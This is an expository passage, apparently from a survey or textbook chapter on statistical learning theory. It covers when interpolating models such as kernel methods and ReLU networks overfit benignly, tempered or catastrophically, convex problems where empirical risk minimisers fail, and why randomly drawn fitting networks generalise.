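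The upper limit on k comes from inputs that lie unusually close together. The closest pair among n random inputs is about n^(−2/d) apart, and fitting their different labels adds about n^(2(kp−d)/d) to the p-th power of the norm. Once k exceeds 2d/p, this is more than the combined contribution of all the ordinary bumps, and the estimate based on summing over neighbourhoods no longer holds. Karhadkar and colleagues need the stricter limit of 1.5d/p to control random fluctuations in the total. Nothing in the argument is evidence that smoother interpolators would generalise better.

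### Kernel interpolation at any width

For p = 2, the smoothest interpolator often has an explicit formula. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and kernel interpolation predicts

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), with a = **K**⁻¹y,

where **K** is the matrix of similarities between training inputs. Each kernel has its own norm, and this function has the smallest norm of all interpolators. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), corresponds to a Sobolev norm with k = (d + 1)/2. The norm of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²), penalises derivatives of every order.

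Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that no choice of the width w, even one based on the data, makes interpolation with the Laplace kernel safe in any fixed odd dimension. The proof covers all widths in two cases. If w is at least of the order of the distance between inputs, the function is smooth on that scale and has a constant error around the noisy labels, as above. If w is much smaller, the function drops back towards zero between the inputs. Its mean square is then at most two thirds of the true function's, so its squared distance from the true function is at least (1 − √(2/3))² ≈ 3.4% of the true function's mean square.

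Label noise does not cause the error in the second case. If the true function were zero everywhere, interpolation with a very narrow kernel would be nearly optimal, because it would predict zero except in tiny regions around the training inputs.

In *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, Buchholz (2022) extended the result to even dimensions and to a range of other kernels, with smoothness between d/2 and 3d/4. This includes the Laplace kernel in every dimension above two. When the smoothness is fractional, the norm also depends on how distant parts of the function relate, so adding up separate bumps no longer works. Buchholz instead wrote the squared norm of the interpolator as yᵀ**K**⁻¹y and bounded the eigenvalues of **K** from below on well-separated subsets of the inputs. The upper limit of 3d/4 matches the one in the 2026 theorem for p = 2.

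Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels fail too, but the proof does not cover them because the closest pair of inputs dominates their norm. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, avoid this problem by placing the inputs on a regular grid, where no pair is unusually close. They show that interpolation with the Gaussian, Laplace and other common kernels fails to recover any non-zero true function, whatever the kernel width, even if it is chosen from the data.

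### Eigenvalues and the three regimes

How large is the remaining error? Mallinar and colleagues estimated it by treating kernel regression as linear regression on infinitely many features, the eigenfunctions of the kernel. Their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … play the role of the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For a fixed kernel and a true function that the kernel can represent, the eigenvalue conditions from linear regression then carry over:

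| Eigenvalues λᵢ | Ridge penalty | Limit of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Fixed and positive | σ² (benign) | Gaussian kernel with a penalty |
| 1/(i·lnᵅ i) with α > 1 | None | σ² (benign) | No well-known kernel in fixed dimension |
| i^(−α) with α > 1 | None | ασ² (tempered) | Laplace kernel |
| i^(−ln i), or falling faster | None | Infinity (catastrophic) | Gaussian kernel |

The ridge penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of **K**.

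The factor α follows from the formula with κ for linear regression. If Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is again the share of direction i that the model learns, the risk for large n is about

σ² · n / Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ).

The sum in the denominator counts the directions that the model learns only partially. The fewer there are, the more the fitted noise affects new predictions. If λᵢ = i^(−α), replacing the sums with integrals and integrating by parts gives Σᵢ Lᵢ² = (1 − 1/α)n. The denominator is therefore n/α, and the risk is ασ².

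The eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall as i^(−(d+1)/d), where d is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. So α = 1 + 1/d and the excess risk is σ²/d, which is a third of the noise variance in three dimensions and a tenth in ten. The estimate is the same for very wide ReLU networks whose weights hardly change during training, because the eigenvalues of the kernel that describes them, the neural tangent kernel, fall at the same rate. The dimension d can be much smaller than the number of measurements in each input, for instance in photographs with thousands of pixels.

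In d dimensions, the i-th eigenvalue of the Gaussian kernel falls roughly as exp(−i^(2/d)). With n training examples, the model learns nearly all of the first n directions and almost nothing of the rest, with only about (d/2)n^(1−2/d) directions in between. If the eigenvalues have exactly this form, the risk with 10,000 examples is about 10,000σ² in two dimensions, 50σ² in four and 1.5σ² in ten. In every fixed dimension the risk tends to infinity as the number of examples grows, but in high dimensions it takes a great deal of data to become large.

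Mallinar and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with pure noise as labels. The error levelled off with the Laplace kernel and grew with the Gaussian kernel. In higher dimensions, this growth began later and was slower. A small ridge penalty made the Gaussian kernel benign.

The shapes of the fitted functions explain the difference between the two kernels. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak, so a sum of such kernels can have a kink at every training input and turn back soon after passing through a wrong label. A sum of Gaussian kernels has no kinks. Bending it sharply at one point requires large weights of opposite sign, which cause swings elsewhere, much like those of a polynomial through n points.

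The derivation is not rigorous, because it treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. In one dimension we can check it exactly. As the inputs become dense, interpolation with a fixed-width Laplace kernel approaches piecewise-linear interpolation, so its risk approaches (5/3)σ². The formula gives 2σ², which is in the right regime but overstates the excess risk by half. Mallinar and colleagues found close agreement with ασ² in simulations, but those used artificial features that were in fact Gaussian. The value of σ²/d for the Laplace kernel is therefore better read as a rate than as the exact excess risk.

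### A smooth function with narrow spikes

Rakhlin and Zhai's two cases suggest a way out: use a wide kernel for the signal and a very narrow one for the noise. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, showed that this works in any fixed dimension. The combined kernel has the form

K(x, x′) + ρ·S(x, x′),

where K is an ordinary smooth kernel, S is a spike of height 1 that is much narrower than the distances between inputs, and ρ is a small positive number. Since S is almost zero between different training inputs, its matrix is close to the identity, and the weights are

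a ≈ (**K** + ρI)⁻¹y.

These are the weights of kernel ridge regression with penalty ρ. At a new input the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the prediction is that of ridge regression. At a training input xᵢ, the spike adds ρaᵢ, which equals yᵢ minus the ridge prediction. If ridge regression predicts 0.4 where the label is −1, the function has a spike of height −1.4 there. If ρ and the spike width shrink at suitable rates as n grows, the function fits every label and its excess risk falls at the best possible rate.

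The fitted function has the same form as the good interpolator built from a histogram, but here it follows from minimising a norm. The norm is unusual, though, because it makes narrow spikes cheap. Measured by an ordinary Sobolev norm, the function is far from the smoothest interpolator, and Haas and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. For smoothness between d/2 and 3d/4, they consider any function that meets two conditions:

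- its training loss is at most (1 − c)σ² for some fixed c > 0;
- its norm is at most a constant times that of the smoothest interpolator.

For large n, its excess risk is then at least a constant times σ². Karhadkar and colleagues later extended the result for exact interpolators to values of p other than 2, other losses and more general noise.

The harm begins before the training loss reaches zero, because the first condition does not require interpolation. Kernel regression meets the second condition with any ridge penalty, or with gradient descent stopped at any time, so it is inconsistent whenever its training loss stays a fixed fraction below the noise variance. This agrees with the rule that, for the best ridge solution in linear regression, the training loss times the test loss is about σ⁴. Under that rule, if the test loss tends to σ², so does the training loss.

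Mallinar and colleagues observed this turning point in a small ReLU network that learned a constant function on a sphere in five dimensions from labels with a noise variance of 1. The test loss was close to the Bayes risk early in training, began to rise once the training loss fell below 1, and settled at a higher but finite level.

Spiky interpolation has other drawbacks besides the large derivatives. It doesn't predict better than the ridge regression it contains, and someone still has to choose ρ, just as they would a penalty. Its predictions also change abruptly near the training inputs. If a patient's measurements exactly match an earlier patient's, the prediction is that earlier patient's noisy outcome, while ridge regression would draw on similar patients as well. *Mind the spikes* shows that fitting the noise can be harmless in low dimensions, but gives no reason to prefer it.

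Error measures that include derivatives are stricter than the mean squared error. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that minimum-norm interpolation with a bounded kernel is always inconsistent in certain norms only slightly stronger than the L2 norm used in the squared loss.

Haas and colleagues also prove that infinitely wide ReLU networks in the neural tangent regime do not overfit benignly when the input dimension is fixed and at least two. Adding a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU fixes this, because the oscillations can fit the noise with little effect on the smooth part of the learned function. They trained a two-layer network with this activation on two-dimensional inputs until it fitted the noisy labels, and it still predicted well without early stopping or a penalty. Switching to the plain ReLU after training, with the same weights,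 removed the spikes and left the smooth part.

They conclude that the smoothness of the estimator, not the dimension, determines whether overfitting can be benign. Overfitting can indeed be benign in any dimension, since a suitable kernel exists in each. For a standard kernel, however, the dimension still strongly affects how much interpolation harms generalisation, as the estimates for the Laplace and Gaussian kernels show.

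### One-dimensional ReLU networks

The one-dimensional network that Joshi and colleagues studied, whose overfitting is tempered under absolute loss and catastrophic under squared loss, does not correspond to any kernel. It is the two-layer ReLU network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data, and finding it amounts to minimising

∫ √(1 + x²) · |f″(x)| dx

over all interpolators f, where f″ is the second derivative. This is the total amount of bending, with bends far from zero costing slightly more.

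Joining neighbouring points with straight lines puts a bend at every input. Where two neighbouring bends go in the same direction, the network can replace them with a single larger bend between the two inputs by extending the straight lines on either side until they meet. The fit at the inputs and the total bending stay the same, but the single bend has a lower penalty because the factor √(1 + x²) is convex. The function therefore overshoots the labels and forms a spike between the inputs.

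For inputs drawn at random and the loss |f(x) − y|ᵖ, Joshi and colleagues prove the following:

| Loss | Limit of the risk |
|---|---|
| p from 1 up to, but not including, 2 | At most a constant times 1/(2 − p) times the risk of f⋆ |
| p = 2 (squared loss) or more | Infinity |

A rough count shows why the change comes at p = 2. Neighbouring inputs are typically about 1/n apart. Suppose an interval of this length lies between two much shorter ones of length ε/n, and the labels differ by about 1 across each short interval. The lines through the two close pairs have slopes of about n/ε, and if both rise towards the middle, they meet at a height of about 1/(2ε). A given interval is this short with a probability of about ε, so the fraction of intervals with such neighbours on both sides is about ε². Spikes of this height therefore contribute about

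ε² · (1/ε)ᵖ = ε^(2−p)

to the average loss. If p < 2, the contributions shrink as the spikes get taller, and their sum stays finite. If p = 2, spikes of heights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on all contribute equally, and larger samples contain taller spikes, so the squared loss keeps growing, at a rate of about ln n by this estimate. An even grid has no short intervals, which is why the overfitting there is tempered, for every p.

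Even under absolute loss, the result holds only with high probability. The expected risk, averaged over training sets, is infinite. Beyond the outermost input, the network continues the line through the last two points, which can be extremely steep if the points are very close together. Such training sets are rare, but their errors are large enough to make the average infinite. Mallinar and colleagues define their regimes by the expected risk, so by their definition the network overfits catastrophically under absolute loss too.

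Joshi and colleagues point out that none of this happens if training balances the training loss against the size of the weights instead of requiring an exact fit. The risk then converges to the Bayes risk under mild conditions, and its expectation is finite.

In classification, only the sign of the function matters, so a tall spike does no more harm than a low one of the same width. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) studies two-layer networks on data where the correct class is always the same and noise flips some of the labels. In one dimension the overfitting is tempered. With n training examples, it becomes benign when the input dimension is at least of order n² ln n, or about seven million for 1,000 examples. Random inputs in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so fitted noise hardly affects predictions elsewhere,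 as in the linear example with 100,000 weak directions. Karhadkar and colleagues describe the range between a fixed dimension and such high ones as an open problem.

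## Convex problems whose only minimiser overfits

Many of the failures so far came from fitting label noise, and the training loss usually had good minimisers as well as bad ones. But some problems have no labels and a convex training loss whose only minimiser still generalises badly. Simple methods that stop short of the minimum solve these problems with few examples.

### Coordinates that no example reveals

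In stochastic convex optimisation, the learner chooses a vector w of d weights from the unit ball, ‖w‖ ≤ 1. Each example z defines a loss f(w, z). With n independent examples, the training loss R̂(w) is the average of f(w, zᵢ), and the population risk is R(w) = E[f(w, z)]. The excess risk of w is R(w) minus the lowest risk of any vector in the ball.

The loss must be convex in w, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum is then global, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The loss must also be Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two weight vectors differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. We take L = 1 unless stated otherwise.

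Let each example be a string of d random bits, and let

f(w, z) = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ².

The population risk is ‖w‖²/2, and w = 0 has zero loss on every possible example. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses the square root of this sum, and the same argument applies. The paper describes the task as finding the centre of a distribution from observations with missing coordinates. Here the centre is 0, and zᵢ = 1 means the example reveals coordinate i.

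With 10 examples and 10,240 coordinates, each coordinate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being revealed, so about 10 remain unseen. The vector w that is 1 in one of these and 0 everywhere else has a training loss of 0, but its population risk is 1/2, the highest in the ball. With infinitely many coordinates, some remain unseen however large the sample is.

However, w = 0 is also a global minimiser. Gradient descent started at zero stays there, and the minimum-norm rule also selects it. So far, this is another problem with both good and bad minimisers.

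### Making the bad minimiser the only one

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove the good minimiser by adding a small term to the loss:

0.01 · Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ(wᵢ − 1)².

The training loss now has exactly one minimiser. In an unseen coordinate, only the added term depends on the weight, and that term is lowest at wᵢ = 1. The unconstrained minimiser therefore has a norm of at least 1, so the minimiser within the unit ball lies on the boundary. Every vector on the boundary has a population risk of at least 1/2, while w = 0 has a risk of at most 0.01.

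Learnability requires uniform convergence in supervised classification but not in this more general setting, because other methods can still learn the problem even though minimising the training loss fails.

The example has two weaknesses. It needs about 2ⁿ coordinates, a 302-digit number for 1,000 examples. The bad solution's training loss is also only minutely lower than that of a good solution. If the first unseen coordinate is number 1,000, setting all the unseen weights to zero raises the training loss by less than 10⁻³⁰², far below a computer's rounding error, and gives a solution with a risk of about 0.01. An algorithm would be harmed only if it found the minimum with extreme precision.

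### How many dimensions the failure needs

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the number of dimensions from exponential to linear in n. The construction uses the fact that a space of d dimensions has room for 2^(d/6) unit vectors with angles of at least 60° between them. Each example selects a random half V of these vectors, and the loss is

f(w, V) = max{ 1/2, the largest v·w over all v in V }.

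At each of the unit vectors, the loss on an example is 1 if the example includes that vector and 1/2 otherwise, so the population risk is 3/4. A vector that none of the n training examples includes has a training loss of 1/2, which is the minimum. Each vector has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of being missed in this way. If n ≤ d/6, there are enough vectors that the probability of missing at least one is above 1/2. With 1,000 examples in 6,000 dimensions, it is therefore more likely than not that some minimiser has an excess risk of 1/4.

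Feldman shows that a similar failure can occur when the loss is smooth, and when training adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the loss is bounded but not Lipschitz, some minimiser can fail in just two dimensions, however many training examples there are.

For Lipschitz losses, Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a nearly matching upper bound. Up to constants and logarithms, every minimiser has an excess risk of at most ε once there are

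d/ε + 1/ε²

examples. Uniform convergence requires about d/ε². For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 million examples instead of 110,000.

Convexity reduces the number of examples needed. After we subtract a linear approximation at the best w, which is easy to estimate, the remaining difference in loss is never negative on any example. For ε = 0.01, checking whether such a quantity averages ε or 2ε is like telling a coin that lands heads 1% of the time from one that lands heads 2% of the time. This takes about 1/ε tosses, whereas telling 49% from 51% takes about 1/ε². So minimising the training loss is safe for these problems when there are many more examples than weights.

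Feldman's bound concerns the worst minimiser, which an algorithm might avoid. Livni (2024) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that ordinary gradient descent can do as badly as the worst minimiser. With T steps of the standard size 1/√T, where T is at most about n^1.5, its excess risk can be of order d/n + 1/√n.

In Feldman's construction, w = 0 is still a minimiser. Feldman left open whether a bad minimiser could be the only one in a linear number of dimensions. It was also unclear whether the bad minimiser's training loss could be noticeably lower than that of every good solution.

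### A problem where every near-minimiser fails

*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) answered both questions. For every sample size n, it constructs a convex problem in 6n dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, every w whose training loss is within a constant times n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a positive constant. Neither constant depends on n. With 10,000 examples, the margin is of order one in a million, compared with 2⁻ⁿ or less in the earlier construction.

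We cannot rely on a random linear term added to Feldman's loss to favour a bad direction by chance. Averages of linear functions converge uniformly, so the term's effect on the sample is close to its effect on the population. We also cannot choose the term in advance to favour the bad direction, since that direction depends on the sample. Burla and Livni instead build a loss that decodes the sample from the weights and maps it to a bad direction.

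An example is simply a number i between 1 and 2n, with all numbers equally likely. After n draws, at least half of the numbers are still unseen. The weights consist of 2n "message" weights and 4n "code" weights, and the loss adds up four terms:

- The message term pushes message weight i down and the others slightly up. Its average over all 2n numbers is zero, so it does not affect the population risk. On the sample, it makes the weights of seen numbers negative and those of unseen numbers positive.
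- The code term is a version of Feldman's loss. An error-correcting code assigns a direction to every pattern of 2n signs, with different patterns well separated. Example i penalises the directions whose pattern has a plus in position i.
- The link term finds the sign pattern that best matches the message weights, and rewards code weights that point in the direction of that pattern. It is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions.
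- Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

If n = 3 and the sample is 2, 5, 5, the message weights take the signs + − + + − +. The link term then pulls the 12 code weights towards the direction assigned to this pattern. The loss on 2 or 5 does not penalise this direction, because the pattern has a minus in those positions. The loss on each of the other four numbers does, so the loss on a new example penalises it with probability 2/3.

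Solutions near the minimum fail because the training loss is strongly convex. A function is λ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as (λ/2)‖w‖², so that

R̂(w) ≥ R̂(ŵ) + (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²

for its minimiser ŵ. Here λ = n^(−3/2). If the training loss of w exceeds the minimum by only a small fraction of λ, then w is close to ŵ, and the Lipschitz condition makes its risk almost as high. Even a random choice among all such near-minimisers would fail.

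However, the theorem's lower bound on the excess risk is small. With the settings in the proof, it is a constant below 0.0001, while the largest possible excess risk is 2. The bound does not shrink as n grows, and the proof does not try to optimise its constants, but the theorem does not show a failure as large as the 1/2 in the example with random bits.

### Training for too long

Gradient descent with step size η and T steps brings the training loss to within about η + 1/(ηT) of the minimum. If η is small and ηT is at least of order n^(3/2), the result is one of the near-minimisers that the theorem covers, so it has a constant excess risk. Burla and Livni also analyse the path towards the minimum. In 6n dimensions, with ηT > √n, the excess risk can be at least of order

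√( ηT / n^(3/2) ),

up to a constant maximum. Earlier lower bounds of order η√T left open the possibility that very long training is harmless if the steps are small enough. The new bound excludes this, since it grows with ηT however small the steps are. The best known upper bound on the generalisation gap is of order η√T + ηT/n, so the exact rate at which longer training does harm is still unknown. The new lower bound also doesn't apply to smooth losses.

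Early stopping avoids the problem if the steps are small. With n² steps of size n^(−3/2), gradient descent has an excess risk of order 1/√n on every problem in this setting. With n steps of size n^(−1/2), it is also guaranteed to bring the training loss within about 1/√n of the minimum. But by Livni's theorem, its excess risk can then be constant when d is proportional to n.

### Why a penalty works

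Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss makes it λ-strongly convex. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to show that the minimiser hardly depends on any single example. Suppose we replace one of the n examples and the minimiser moves from ŵ to ŵ′. Only one term of the average has changed, so the training loss of ŵ′ on the original sample exceeds the minimum by at most (2L/n)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖. By strong convexity, it exceeds the minimum by at least (λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖². Together these give

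‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ ≤ 4L/(λn),

and the loss on any example changes by at most 4L²/(λn).

This property, called stability, limits the generalisation gap. The expected population risk of ŵ equals the expected loss of ŵ′ on the removed example, which was not used to train ŵ′. That loss is within 4L²/(λn) of ŵ's loss on the same example, which is part of ŵ's training loss. The expected gap is therefore at most 4L²/(λn) in any number of dimensions.

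The penalty adds at most λ/2 to the risk, so the best λ and the resulting excess risk are both of order 1/√n. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.03, the expected excess risk is at most about 0.03. The penalised solution's training loss can exceed the minimum by up to 0.015, far more than the distance of order one in a million within which every solution can fail. Burla and Livni leave open whether all solutions can fail at distances between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2) from the minimum.

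In the example with random bits, the penalty changes the weight of an unseen coordinate j to c/(c + λ/2), where c = 0.01 · 2⁻ʲ. For j = 1,000 this is practically zero. Without the penalty, the added term alone would determine the weight.

Restricting w to a smaller ball would not have the same effect as the penalty. If the centre of the distribution is 0, the radius must shrink to zero as n grows, but if the centre is a unit vector, the radius must tend to 1, so no choice of radius made in advance suits both. The penalty works by making the solution stable, even though uniform convergence can still fail for the penalised loss.

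### Why a single pass works

One-pass SGD uses each example for one step and returns the average of the weights across steps. The weights at each step do not depend on the example about to be used, so the gradient on that example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk R. SGD is therefore in effect minimising R instead of R̂.

Let w⋆ be the best vector in the ball and gₜ the gradient at step t. Since projecting back onto the ball never increases the distance to w⋆,

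‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w⋆) + η².

By convexity, the expected value of gₜ·(wₜ − w⋆) is at least the expected excess risk of wₜ. Adding up the n steps from w = 0 gives

average excess risk ≤ 1/(2ηn) + η/2,

which equals 1/√n for η = 1/√n. The averaged weights do at least as well. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01 in any dimension. A second pass would break the argument, because the weights would then depend on the examples.

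In *Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues argue that regularisation explains the success of both methods, because the one-pass algorithm approximately solves a penalised problem. Burla and Livni are less convinced, citing later work in which neither regularisation nor implicit bias fully explains generalisation in this setting. They also note that SGD need not come close to minimising the training loss.

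### How much a worst case proves

These problems are artificial. Burla and Livni's loss depends on the sample size and contains a maximum over 2^(2n) sign patterns. They reply that SGD and penalised minimisation succeed on every convex Lipschitz problem, including this one. The success of these methods therefore cannot come from a property that all minimisers of convex training losses share. This is a fair answer to the claim that convexity alone makes minimisers generalise well, but it does not show that minimisers usually generalise badly.

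There is also reason to expect few such failures in supervised learning, where the loss in most convex problems depends on w only through a linear prediction w·x. For the loss to be convex in w for both positive and negative labels, the prediction must essentially be both convex and concave in w, and therefore linear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that for such losses, uniform convergence holds at a rate of order 1/√n in any dimension, provided that the weights and inputs have bounded norms.

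The condition on the norms matters because isotropic Gaussian inputs with p components have length about √p. The bound is then of order √(p/n) and guarantees nothing when p > n. This is why minimum-norm regression could fail badly in the earlier examples even though its predictions are linear. The training loss of a neural network is not convex in the weights, so neither the guarantees nor the counterexamples apply directly.

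### Minimisers that improve too slowly

Minimising the training loss can also work, but inefficiently. Suppose the true function on the d-dimensional unit cube is convex and 1-Lipschitz, and the labels contain Gaussian noise. A natural method is least squares over all convex 1-Lipschitz functions. In a fixed dimension, these functions are too restricted to fit large noisy samples exactly, and the excess risk tends to zero. But when d ≥ 5, it does so more slowly than necessary, according to results reviewed in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur and Rakhlin, 2021).

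The benchmark is the minimax rate, the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for all functions in the class. Ignoring logarithms, the rates are:

| Dimension d | Minimax rate | Least squares | Data needed to halve the error, minimax | Data needed to halve the error, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 5 | n^(−4/9) | n^(−2/5) | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
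| 8 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/4) | 8 times | 16 times |
| 12 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/6) | 16 times | 64 times |

The change after d = 4 comes from the size of the class. To approximate every function in it to within ε, we need about exp(ε^(−α)) functions, where α = d/2 for this class. For α < 2, least squares achieves the minimax rate of n^(−2/(2+α)). For α > 2, its rate can be as slow as n^(−1/α), which gives the n^(−2/d) in the table.

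As in linear regression, the excess risk is the sum of a variance and a squared bias, where the bias is now the distance between the average fitted function and the true one. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin, 2023) proves that the variance is at most a constant times the minimax rate for any closed convex class, however large, so the slowdown must come from bias. The theorem assumes fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, and the paper extends it to random inputs under conditions that hold for many classical models.

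Suppose the inputs are fixed, and let ε² be the minimax rate. About exp(nε²) balls of radius ε cover the class, so at least one of them contains the fitted function with probability at least about exp(−nε²). Gaussian noise in n dimensions is so concentrated that almost every noise vector is within a few times ε, in root mean square distance per label, of any set with this probability. Least squares projects the labels onto a convex set, which never increases distances, so the fitted function is almost always within a few times ε of the centre of one fixed ball. The bias is the distance from that centre to the true function, which can be large.

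The same argument applies to every function whose training loss is within about ε² of the minimum. In the problem with random bits, choosing a better minimiser was enough, but here all the near-minimisers are close to the same biased function. Averaging fits from independent samples would not help either, because it reduces only the variance. Kur and colleagues suggest looking for efficient ways to correct the bias.

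Least squares converges faster for some true functions than for others. Kur and Rakhlin report an error of about n^(−4/d) for d ≥ 5 when the true function consists of a few linear pieces. In eight dimensions that is n^(−1/2), faster than the minimax rate of n^(−1/3) for the whole class. For fixed inputs, Kur and colleagues give a new proof that no other method beats least squares by more than a constant factor on every function in the class.

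## A network drawn at random from all that fit the data

The constructions in the earlier sections prove that a neural network can fit its training data and still fail on new inputs, but they don't show how often this happens. Unlike some convex problems, where every minimiser fails, a neural network usually has both good and bad minimisers. To find out which kind is typical, researchers can pick networks at random from all those that fit the data and measure their test error. If most of these networks predict well, the architecture itself favours good minimisers, so the training algorithm doesn't need to be biased towards them.

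### Guess and check

The guess-and-check rule draws all the weights at random, for instance uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training example correctly. The chance of getting a certain kind of network is then that kind's share of the volume that all fitting networks occupy in the space of weights.

Chiang and colleagues used this rule in 2022 to support what they called the volume hypothesis. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) summarises it as the claim that networks that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that do not. On this view, SGD finds good minimisers mainly because there are so many of them, and its implicit bias is secondary.

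Guess-and-check is far too slow for practical use. Labelling inputs by coin toss fits 32 examples from two classes about once in 4 billion attempts, and the number of attempts needed with networks also grows exponentially with the number of examples.

### Counting the copies of a small network

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) explains why a random fitting network can generalise. The paper assumes that the labels contain no noise and that some network in the class computes them correctly. Let P be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the correct function exactly. This function fits every training set, so guess-and-check needs at most about 1/P draws on average. We could make these draws before seeing the data, so guess-and-check in effect chooses from a list of about 1/P functions fixed in advance, however many functions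 the architecture can represent.

A function with a test error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The expected number of such functions on the list that fit the data is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/P, and this is small once n is well above ln(1/P)/ε. The exact theorem says that the network has a test error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

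n ≥ [ ln(1/P) + 3 ln(2/δ) ] / ε.

P can be surprisingly large because a big network can imitate a small one in very many ways. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and each neuron also has a bias and a scaling factor that multiplies its weighted input. A small network with wₗ neurons in layer l computes the correct labels, and the large network has the same depth but Wₗ neurons in layer l. The large network computes the same function if some of its neurons copy the small network and all the others have a scaling factor and bias of zero. Those other neurons always output zero, so the weights leading into and out of them can take any values. Counting only the parameters that need a specific value gives

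ln(1/P) ≤ ln Q · Σₗ (wₗwₗ₋₁ + 2Wₗ),

where w₀ is the number of inputs. The total number of weights grows with the product of neighbouring widths, but this bound grows only with their sum.

For a numerical example, take 20 inputs, two hidden layers, one output and Q = 4, and suppose a network with 10 neurons in each hidden layer computes the labels. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds require the following numbers of examples:

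| Hidden width | Parameters | Examples needed for a random fitting network | Examples needed for every fitting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,502 | 10,000 | 170,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 million | 60,000 | 14 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 560,000 | 1.4 billion |

The last column applies the classical bound for a finite class, which counts every setting of the parameters. Without the scaling factors, silencing a neuron means setting all its outgoing weights to zero, which raises the 60,000 in the second row to about 156,000.

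The share of bad networks also shrinks exponentially as n grows. Under the same theory, with 120,000 examples and the network of width 1,000, the share of fitting networks with a test error of 10% or more is below 10⁻⁴³⁵, except for extremely unlikely training sets. An algorithm that doesn't sample by volume can still reach a bad network, as SGD did when it started from weights that had fitted random labels.

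### Where the preference comes from

Drawing weights uniformly at random favours simple functions only because more weight settings produce them. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of C bits, where a computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that needs only 20 bits, marker included, leaves the other C − 20 bits free, so a random string encodes it with probability 2⁻²⁰ whatever the value of C. If each function had exactly one string, all functions would be equally likely. P therefore plays the same role as the weight P(h) in the bound that Wilson favours, except that here the architecture determines its value.

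So networks drawn at random from those that fit the data generalise well only if the architecture makes the correct function common. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions. They point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set and the weights.

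With real data we don't know how small a correct network can be. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the size of ImageNet and ResNet18's test error of 30%. Their bound would explain that error if a network with an eighth of ResNet18's channels in each layer (about 241,000 parameters) classified the images perfectly, but no known network of any size does.

For real-valued labels without noise, the error can reach exactly zero. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) shows this for models smooth enough to equal their power series, which includes networks with sigmoid activations but not ReLU networks. If the model has p parameters and the set of parameters that compute the correct function has dimension q, p − q + 1 examples are enough. Each example that the model fits exactly lowers the dimension of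 the set of wrong solutions by at least one. After p − q + 1 examples, this dimension is below q, so the wrong solutions take up none of the volume.

Linear regression has no redundancy because only one weight vector is correct. Therefore q = 0 and the theorem requires p + 1 examples, so it does not apply when there are more parameters than examples. The theorem also requires an exact fit to the labels and has no counterpart for noisy labels.

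### Random networks that fit wrong labels

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, added label noise. They studied deep networks with weights of 0 or 1, neurons that output 0 or 1, and inputs made of bits. A small network determines the correct label, and noise flips a fraction ε of the labels. A random network that fits all n noisy labels then has an expected test error of about

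2ε(1 − ε)

if the flips are independent of the inputs, and at most about

1 − 2^(−H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

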